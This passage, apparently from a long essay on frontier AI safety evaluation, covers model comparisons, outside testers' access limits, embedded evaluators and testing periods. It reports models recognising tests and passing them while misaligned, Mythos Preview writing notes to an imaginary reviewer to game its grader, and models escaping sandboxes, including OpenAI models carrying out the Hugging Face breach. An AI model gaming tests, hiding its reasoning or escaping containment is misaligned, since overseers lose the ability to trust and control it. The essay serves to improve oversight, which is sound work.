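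The comparison has to cover each dangerous ability separately, because models cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall but less capable in some areas. Even a successor may do worse on a particular measure. According to thezvi, Anthropic's scores for how well a model could substitute for its researchers were 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for Model 2. A developer that looked only at these scores might have concluded that Mythos 5 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview on difficult software tasks. Anthropic avoided part of this problem with Opus 4.8 by testing cybersecurity separately, and found the model substantially behind Mythos Preview in that area.

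A model's tendencies may not follow its abilities. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7 but somewhat less robust in several settings where it worked as an agent, including against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic found that its safeguards closed the gap in practice, but the example still shows that a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved, and why Anthropic needed to assess the model's alignment as well as its ability.

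How people will use a model also matters. Because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 for general access, it also analysed whether the model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. A model half as likely as its predecessor to cause harm in any one use will cause 50 times as much harm if people use it 100 times as often.

Comparisons also carry forward any mistake in the original assessment. If the oversights in Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview had led the company to underestimate that model, an accurate finding that Opus 4.8 was weaker would be less reassuring than it looked.

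Small differences can also accumulate. If evaluators judge each of five successive models "not significantly better" than the last because it is only 5 per cent better, the fifth will be about 28 per cent better than the model originally assessed. In its biology tests for Opus 4.6, Anthropic declined to use scores on one set of creative biology questions as strong evidence for ruling out a threshold, partly because gradual changes could have a "frog-boiling effect". Comparing each model with those whose risks the company has already analysed is better than comparing it with the last release, but this gives weak protection if the latest analysis was itself mainly a comparison.

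Comparisons are also less reliable when the test conditions change. In the virus-planning trial, the people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5, which would suggest that the newer model was less helpful. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain some of the difference.

METR used a related shortcut for Mythos 5, relying partly on the general trend in models' abilities. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The trend alone would be weak support for this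 conclusion, because tasks that cannot establish an upper limit may also fail to reveal an unusually large jump in ability. The mistakes METR saw are better evidence. For instance, on an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the case for it

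By August 2026, Anthropic's argument about misalignment no longer depended on one test or survey. Its *Risk Report* (2026) based the argument on eight main claims about what its models could do in secret, how likely they were to have bad goals, and how likely safeguards were to stop them. One claim was that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly was "very unlikely". Four narrower arguments supported this claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic had trained its current models, and its alignment tests. None of the four supported a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two supported only "somewhat unlikely".

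Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose the first argument leaves a 20 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and each of three others is three times as likely to look reassuring when the model is fine as when it is misaligned. If those three are independent, they reduce the chance to about 0.9 per cent. If one flaw undermines all three in the same way, they count as a single argument and reduce it only to about 7.7 per cent. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a flaw, because it would affect both the current alignment tests and much of what Anthropic thought it had learned from earlier models. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that this ability might be more common than the company believed.

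Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models still had limited abilities. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

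That doubt matters more than the agreement. If it is justified, the assessment comes close to what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness. If confidence rests mainly on the model's limited ability, the verdict depends on something that saturated tests can no longer measure well. That argument will also weaken with each more capable model, even if nothing goes wrong.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing an early-warning threshold need not mean that a catastrophe is likely, so evidence that the risk is low is not enough to show that a model is below the threshold.

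More evidence may not settle such disputes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers saw extensive confidential material about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to combine it.

### Making these verdicts easier to check

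The staff survey does better than it first appears on one of the four questions about shortcuts, whether a failure would show. It contained a prediction with a deadline, so Anthropic could have gone back three months later, tried the best scaffold then available and recorded whose predictions were right. After a few rounds, it would have had some evidence about how far to trust its staff's forecasts. Comparisons with earlier models are harder to check this way, because if the first assessment was wrong, every later comparison can be accurate and still give the wrong verdict.

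Neither method alone provides much independence. Anthropic could improve the survey with little effort by collecting probabilities anonymously and following up a random selection of answers, including the reassuring ones. Repeating a full assessment at fixed intervals, however small the latest improvement seems, would help with comparisons. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports already follow this pattern, although a report that mostly updates the previous one could repeat its mistakes.

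Surveys and comparisons can both go out of date quickly. A survey about Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about a model released four months later, and a comparison made for a limited release may not apply to a public one. Developers could reduce confusion by giving each verdict an expiry date and naming the changes, such as a better scaffold or wider access, that would invalidate it sooner.

Readers knew more about these shortcuts than about many others, because Anthropic published the initial survey answers and said which earlier model it had used for comparison. But someone who read only "0 of 16" would not have known that five people had first answered differently, or that a "no" could mean a 49 per cent chance. Publishing the range of probabilities next to the verdict would take one extra line and let readers judge whether the remaining doubt was acceptable for the harm in question. A 10 per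 cent chance of being wrong might be tolerable for a model that makes mistakes in spreadsheets but not for one that could help build a biological weapon.

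## Testing from outside with limited access

METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, so it could accept Anthropic's conclusion about the model while doubting much of the argument for it. Other outside evaluators include government bodies such as AISI and companies that publish rankings of models. The developer decides how much any of these evaluators can see, so they often have to take shortcuts.

### What outsiders may lack

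An outside evaluator may not get access to the final model. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment. According to Anthropic, AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

Evaluators may also lack access to a version of the model without safeguards. AISI could switch off the cybersecurity classifiers, but someone who tests the public product measures the model and its filters together. Without the model's written reasoning, evaluators may miss misconduct that only the reasoning reveals, as in the incident with Anthropic's internal research model. They may also know little about how the company uses the model, such as which of its internal agents are monitored.

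Computing power is another limit. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of cyber challenges and found new vulnerabilities in real software. According to Anthropic, CAISI's analyses used tens of millions of tokens. If that was the total, even 90 million tokens over 200 challenges would average only 450,000 each, while AISI has given a single run 50 million. Any failures under such a limit would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

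Harder tests can be expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark in which models would have to exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One developer told Canal that its model could simply find new flaws on the open internet, which would avoid this expense but would mean directing the model to attack real systems.

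Deadlines make all of this worse. CAISI had one week with Opus 4.6, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap. Suppose five testers share a connection that can handle ten runs at a time, each run takes ten hours, and they have five days. They can complete 120 runs, or 24 each. A tester who sees no misbehaviour in 24 runs can only conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that it happens in less than about 12 per cent of runs.

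### Four attempts to test Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, independent testers found that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own products, flagged prompts went automatically to the weaker Opus 4.8. Most testers used the API, which refused flagged prompts but let testers retry them on Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what four groups of testers did.

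| Tester | Share affected | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks in its main index | A blended score that included Opus 4.8's answers |
| Vals AI | Nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | Two sets of scores, with refusals either retried on Opus 4.8 or counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Separate results for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and for all tasks |
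| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests | No verified score |

The choice of method affected some results much more than others. Fable 5's overall score on the Vals AI index was 75.14 per cent with Opus 4.8's help and 74.92 per cent without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removing that help lowered its score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the correct answers behind the higher score.

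A blended score is reasonable for customers, who will get the same mixture of models. Neither Vals AI figure helps estimate how dangerous Fable 5 might be if an attacker got past the classifiers. The higher figure partly measures a different model. The lower one partly measures the filters, so a reader who took that figure as a measure of the model's ability would be falsely reassured. These were mostly tests of usefulness. Testing for dangerous abilities through the public product would have been harder, because the classifiers block those subjects on purpose. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, which would make either score out of date.

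Agents' Last Exam compared models on all tasks and also on only those where the classifiers did not intervene. Comparing every model on that subset was careful, because those tasks might have been easier than the rest. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 23.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 15.8 per cent. The evaluators had to search the logs to separate the tasks, because Claude Code recorded each switch of model in the log and not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers to save time would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

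Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not hand over its private questions. This protected the test for future models but left the foundation with no verified result for Fable 5. Cryptographically secure environments may eventually offer a better option. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses them for tests with proprietary questions.

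### Reporting that a test was inconclusive

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, examined Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary on the system card, Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too good at recognising tests. Apollo's work therefore provides no evidence for or against the model.

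Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes a certain test. If a misaligned model passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 2 per cent. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass only reduces it to 9.5 per cent. If an evaluator published the pass without explaining this, the result would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing about whether the model is misaligned.

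Reporting that a test was inconclusive thus puts thoroughness ahead of efficiency. The evaluator has spent scarce time without getting an answer, and finding one would take new experiments or deeper access. The developer has to delay the release or go ahead with one check fewer. Readers may also treat the missing result as unimportant, and the commentary criticizes Anthropic for doing the same, saying it presented the result as a procedural footnote when it should have been cause for alarm.

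That criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere in the system card that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not say so. It also experimented with suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and concluded that the model would behave only slightly worse if it were much less aware of being tested. An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers cannot repeat that experiment. With this problem in mind, Apollo Research (2026) called in May for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings.

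### Working inside the company

By September, Apollo Research wanted outside evaluators to have more than better access to finished models. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need to work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Testing only the final version, shortly before release, has three limitations. Some of the worst harm may happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use, as on the model. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

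Evaluators may also learn things from earlier versions of a model that they cannot learn from the final one. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. An earlier version might hide its actions less well or reason more legibly. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of interviews by TechCrunch, reports a related proposal from Adam Gleave, who runs the evaluator FAR.AI. He suggests comparing versions to find out when a worrying behaviour began, then examining the training environments that may have rewarded it.

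Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face breach supports the argument's main point. OpenAI's models carried out that attack during testing, so examining the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. It is less clear that an embedded evaluator would have prevented it. Anthropic's own employees had employee-level access, and for months they did not notice that their tests had reached real systems.

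*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026), published five days before Apollo's post, addresses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Evaluators with access still need time, a well-chosen question and some observation that would change their minds. METR's reviewers had difficulty turning access into evidence at Anthropic in October, even with extensive confidential material.

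More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators have as much access as highly privileged employees and be able to talk privately with relevant staff. They also want evaluators to control their own conclusions, publish them with only limited redactions, and keep their funding if the conclusions are unflattering.

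Practice has so far fallen short of this. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such access in September, but the programme OpenAI announced in November with Apollo and three other organisations was narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx observed that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

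This restriction matters because employees know things that are never formally documented. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx told NPR. If the company chooses whom evaluators may talk to, the evaluators are more likely to hear about work-as-imagined. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

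The pilot still gives Apollo far more time than the usual few days. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining training, tests and internal use. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what Apollo could not check.

Evaluators who depend on a company may also hesitate to criticise it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which requires evaluators to check for conflicts of interest. It argues that the standard overlooks pending job offers and cannot stop the hope of future access from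 influencing a current evaluation. Neither source shows that any particular evaluator gave in to this incentive, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that some do not.

Money and publication rights create the same pressure. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, but a company with that control may also be tempted to remove embarrassing findings.

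### What companies do with the findings

Even an evaluator with full access and a clear result depends on the company to act on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies do. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. They classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

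A company counted as having responded only if it documented a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not having responded, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the warnings. Even if they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left 43 per cent of the significant findings unaddressed. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

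If evaluators never hear what the company did with their findings, they also cannot learn which ones were correct or useful, and next time they may spend their few days on the wrong tests. The Belfer Center recommends formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport. A developer could begin voluntarily by publishing a reply to each significant finding, including the ones it rejects.

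### When each assumes that the other has checked

Suppose a developer runs only a few long cyber tests because a government institute will also test the model. The institute has one week, so it skips the long tests, assuming the developer has run them with better access. The system card lists both sets of tests, so readers see two independent checks on cybersecurity, although nobody has properly tested what the model can do over a long run. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding about an internet connection, and Irregular traces most of the problems it has found to controls on internet access.

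A written division of checks would make such a gap visible beforehand. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a good starting point, which is that the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model subverting the people who control it. The work of checking them might be divided like this:

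| Claim | Developer's part | Outside evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | List every training environment and search them all | Choose and inspect a random sample |
| Strong tests find no tendency to subvert | Supply the final model and earlier versions | Design and run separate tests |
| The model never attempted it in internal use | Supply the logs and explain any gaps | Compare the logs with network records |
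| Monitors would detect reasoning about it | Run the monitors | Insert known bad transcripts and count the misses |

Each entry would also need a named person, the model version and a date. Most importantly, an entry without a name would mean "nobody checked this", and the system card would have to say so in those words. The two organisations could write the table in an afternoon and would have to update it whenever the model or the timetable changed.

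The table may lead people to look only for what it lists, as Siddique fears engineers do with a draft written by AI. Evaluators who examine only the developer's claims could also miss a danger that the developer never thought to make a claim about, so they need some time without an assigned task. Dividing the work also removes duplication. This saves effort on routine checks, but checks for the most serious dangers are worth doing twice, so the table could name two people for each of them, who would not compare results until both had finished.

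### Which adaptations hold up

AISI's use of an early snapshot does fairly well on the four questions about shortcuts. Conditions had changed by the time Anthropic finished the model, but AISI rechecked whether its conclusions still held, and Anthropic reported both steps. The remaining weakness is that a brief comparison might miss a behaviour that appeared only in the final version, and the behaviour could then go unnoticed until after release.

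Relying on the developer's word for what outsiders cannot see is much worse. In the interviews that Сизов summarises, Alexander Meinke of Apollo argues that the public depends entirely on companies to check whether a model ever undermined its own training and to report the answer truthfully. A mistake in that check could stay hidden indefinitely. An outside evaluator who repeats the company's answer has not independently verified it, but readers who see the evaluator's name beside it may think they have.

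The Fable 5 testers differed mainly in how much they disclosed. A blended score can hide a large failure in one subject, and it goes out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts its classifiers. Vals AI tested the same restricted model and met the same refusals, but it counted its results in two ways and published both, so readers could see how many answers to science questions came from Opus 4.8.

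## Choosing which shortcuts to keep, limit or stop

Vals AI decided openly how to count the questions that Fable 5 refused. Testers take many other shortcuts without anybody deciding to, often because a colleague did the same last time. A team can turn these habits into decisions by reviewing one of its own evaluations. The procedure below combines the four questions about shortcuts with methods from safety science, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

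### Reviewing an ordinary evaluation

1. **List the shortcuts.** The people who ran a recent evaluation go through it together, from the first task to the report, with the logs open. At each step, they write down what they left out, reduced, reused or delegated, including anything they delegated to a model.
2. **Put the four questions to each shortcut.** Would a failure show, and how soon? Is the check behind it independent? Have conditions changed since the team first accepted it? Do the people who rely on the result know about it? The team also notes how bad a failure would be, and for whom.
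3. **Keep, limit or stop it.** Keeping a shortcut means using it as before. Limiting it means allowing it only under stated conditions, such as a minimum sample size. Stopping it means restoring the missing step.
4. **Record the reason and a trigger for review.** The trigger can be a date, a model capability, or preferably both.

The best evaluation to start with is one in which nothing obvious went wrong. Verhagen and colleagues point out that people find everyday work less threatening to discuss than a case in which somebody was harmed, where blame gets mixed up with the wish to learn. An uneventful evaluation also contains the shortcuts that worked.

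People stop noticing their own habits, so the team needs prompts, such as Hounsgaard's list of 17 rules of thumb. "If you don't say anything, I won't either" might remind two testers of a broken task they both ignored. "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" might remind the team of a network setting that everyone left to one engineer. It also helps if each person makes a list alone before the meeting. The six physicians at the Danish spine centre would have discovered their shared problem as soon as they compared notes.

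A team can usually keep a shortcut if its failures show within a day and do little harm. It should stop a shortcut whose failures could stay hidden and hurt somebody, unless there is also an independent check. Most other shortcuts need limits. Restoring a skipped step takes time from other work, so the team has to decide which work to reduce. If a manager tells testers to read every transcript but gives them no extra hours, they will skim.

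The review trigger matters because AISI once had good reason to accept open internet access and was too slow to reconsider. If models' time horizons keep growing at the rate METR estimated in November, a shortcut that a team approves today will, in a year, apply to models with time horizons about ten times as long. The first model to complete the hardest task in the test suite would be a better trigger than a yearly date, with a date as a backup in case nobody notices.

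### Mapping how small adjustments combine

Some shortcuts are dangerous only in combination, so a list that treats each one separately can miss the danger. Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is one way to look for such combinations. Hounsgaard lists its four principles. Two are the Safety-II ideas that successes and failures have the same source and that everyday adjustments are approximate. The third is that some outcomes emerge from the way the parts of a job interact, without any one part failing. The fourth, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance, is that several small variations can reinforce one another, the way small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

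The analyst divides the work into functions, which are things that people or machines do, and draws each as a hexagon. The six corners stand for the input that starts the function, its output, its preconditions, the resources it uses, its controls (such as a rule or a supervisor), and its time limits. A line joins the output of one function to a corner of another that depends on it. The analyst then asks the people who do the work how much each output varies on a normal day, and follows the lines to see where the variations combine.

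These variations can cause trouble even when nothing breaks. Suppose a test environment arrives a day late, so a tester shortens the trial run and misses a faulty task. The colleague who reads the transcripts now has a backlog and mistakes the model's failure on that task for a lack of ability.

On a map of the tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, "build the network" would have been one function, with a sealed environment as its output. Lines would have connected that output, which nobody had verified, to three functions that had it as a precondition: switching off the classifiers, writing the prompt, and deciding to review most transcripts afterwards instead of watching the runs. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and people who never doubted that the network was sealed might have drawn a map with the same mistake in it.

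People can describe a system well with FRAM and still not know what to do next, which is a known weakness of the method. According to Verhagen and colleagues, FRAM was never intended to "diagnose and fix" a system, although a map may help people find where a change would have the most effect. After using FRAM for six years, Hounsgaard reports that it helps identify the functions where thoroughness is essential, so that managers can give them the right priority and working conditions. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measured result, but it suggests a modest use for the method. A team could map only the steps around a shortcut whose backup check looks doubtful, choose one or two steps to protect, and then test separately whether the protection works.

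### An invented example: four testers and ten days

In this invented example, four testers at an outside organisation have a new model for ten working days, or 40 person-days. They want to know whether it can carry out a long network attack without help, and plan ten runs of each of 40 tasks. Doing every step in full would take 63 person-days. After reviewing their previous evaluation, they agree on this plan:

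| Step | In full (person-days) | Planned (person-days) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the sandbox is sealed | 4 | 4 | Stop relying on the supplier's word |
| Solve each task by the intended route | 3 | 3 | Stop assuming that old tasks still work |
| Prepare and start 400 runs | 6 | 6 | No shortcut |
| Watch the runs live | 8 | 8 | Stop leaving runs unattended |
| Test the grader on known bad transcripts | 3 | 3 | Stop using it untested |
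| Read transcripts | 12 | 5 | Limit to a random 100 |
| Retry tasks with a second scaffold | 10 | 3 | Limit to the 12 nearest misses |
| Repeat tasks on the final version | 6 | 2 | Limit to 12 tasks |
| Run a saturated quiz on hacking | 5 | 0 | Keep skipping it |
| Write the report | 3 | 3 | No shortcut |
| Reserve for surprises | 3 | 3 | No shortcut |
| **Total** | **63** | **40** | |

The team protects the steps whose failure could hurt outsiders or spoil all the later results. An open connection would affect all 400 runs, and an untested grader could miss the same misconduct in each. The team can skip the quiz and lose almost nothing, because the last two models answered nearly every question correctly and another high score would not change the verdict.

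Reading fewer transcripts makes the testers more likely to miss bad runs. If ten of the 400 runs were bad, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about one time in 20. A sample of 240 would be about as likely to include at least one bad run if there were only three. The testers accept the smaller sample because the grader reads all 400 transcripts and recognised 57 of 59 known bad ones. They record that reason and plan to review the decision on 1 March, or when a model first completes their hardest task.

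Protecting one step can also limit another. Two testers watch the runs on each of four days, but nobody is on duty at night, so every run has to end within eight hours. The evaluation therefore cannot show what the model could do in a longer attack.

During the sandbox check, the model finds a way out, and closing it takes two extra person-days. A crash in the scoring software takes two more. The reserve covers three of these four days. The testers had agreed on the first day to cut back the second scaffold next, so they retry eight tasks with it instead of 12. Without that agreement, they might have left the runs unwatched for an afternoon to save time, which would probably have looked harmless.

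The model solves 22 tasks with the first scaffold and two more with the second. The report can say that it solved at least 24 of the 40, but it must also disclose the following:

- Ten of the 16 remaining failures come from a single scaffold, so they are weak evidence that the model could not do those tasks.
- No run lasted longer than eight hours.
- People read 100 transcripts chosen at random, and a grader that had missed two of 59 known bad transcripts read all 400.
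- Most runs used an early snapshot, and the testers repeated only 12 tasks on the final version.
- The model escaped from the sandbox during the preliminary check, before the testers closed the gap.

These disclosures would fill half a page and help the developer decide what to test next, which a score of 24 out of 40 could not do by itself.

### Rules that followed the 2026 incidents

Several of the protected steps in the example resemble rules that evaluators adopted after their tests reached real systems. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows. These organisations must verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is isolated, normally with no internet access. They must also confirm that the tasks are solvable, state limits as instructions,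 and monitor runs live so they can stop any that go out of scope.

Anthropic also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This addresses the problem of changed conditions well, because it tests the sandbox against the model that will run inside it. But one failed escape attempt is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, and the test would not reveal a weakness that the model found and concealed.

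Internet access used to be the default at AISI, but staff must now justify it. Busy people tend to leave defaults alone, so the easiest option is now also the safer one. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

Checking the configuration every time is worthwhile because mistakes seem to be fairly common. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had compromised a system outside the sandbox.

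Live monitoring adds to the computing power each run needs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. At that rate, 100 monitored runs would use as much computing power as 120 unmonitored ones. That seems worthwhile for a cyber test that could reach real systems, but not for a quiz in which the model has no tools.

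A partner's commitment to these rules is still work-as-imagined. Anthropic will know what its partners actually do only if somebody checks how they work, just as the supervisor can't tell from an aircraft mechanic's signature how the work was done.

### Stopping work to catch up on checks

When faults accumulate faster than people can review them, a better checklist will not help much. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its training environments for a month to stop the supply of new faults. It had also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

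During the freeze, the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it while other teams rebuilt the review system. Reviewers had to approve each repaired environment again before anyone could use it, and environments now have to follow an agreed specification.

A pause alone would have helped only temporarily. Suppose that 50 doubtful environments arrive each week and reviewers can deal with 40. After 20 weeks, 200 are waiting. A four-week freeze lets reviewers clear 160, but unless something else changes, the backlog returns to 200 after another 16 weeks. Rebuilding the review process was therefore at least as important as the month without changes.

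Human reviewers remained a weak point because they sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and an automated monitor flags 90 of these along with 90 sound ones. If reviewers correctly dismiss all 90 false alarms but also dismiss one in five of the valid warnings, 18 faulty environments go back into use. With the ten the monitor missed, 28 remain, nearly three times as many as if reviewers had made no mistakes. A second person could find the 18 by rereading only the 108 dismissed warnings, which is far less work than rechecking all 1,000 environments. Anthropic's own remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning.

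Stopping early can lose much less time than a month's freeze. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to satisfy the grader rather than do the task. Staff discarded three days of training, corrected the environments, and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

### Minimum testing periods

Teams can also protect thoroughness by setting aside a fixed time for testing in advance. If a developer cannot release a model before day 20, finishing the tests on day five does not bring the release forward, so testers have less reason to take shortcuts.

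*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on how long outside testers had. It reports that the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, among the longest for a recent model but still only 15 working days. These figures may not be typical, since many developers publish none. The person who compiled them had Opus 4.6 do the research and then spot-checked it.

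*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period of safety testing before a company uses a model internally, a stage that a minimum period before public release would not cover. A developer could use a snapshot of a much more capable model only for safety testing until at least ten days after filing a "hash" of it with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of that exact version, so the developer could not substitute another without being detected. The period might later rise to 90 days, and the auditor could allow exceptions in emergencies, such as when a company needs a new model to counter one that is already doing damage. Training could continue during the wait, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to submit fewer snapshots for testing.

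Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a related waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence, a later milestone. They note that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

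Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm each other. They also measure only how much time a rule would add, not how well anyone would use it. A company could run its usual tests in the first three days of a 14-day period and learn nothing more from the remaining days. A rule that sets a minimum period therefore needs to specify the checks that the extra time is for.

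How much ground a company loses by taking more time depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei also delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He calls this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices can also attract staff and customers, and so put pressure on competitors to copy them. If that happens, companies will lose less ground by delaying as more of them do it.

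### Holding back a release

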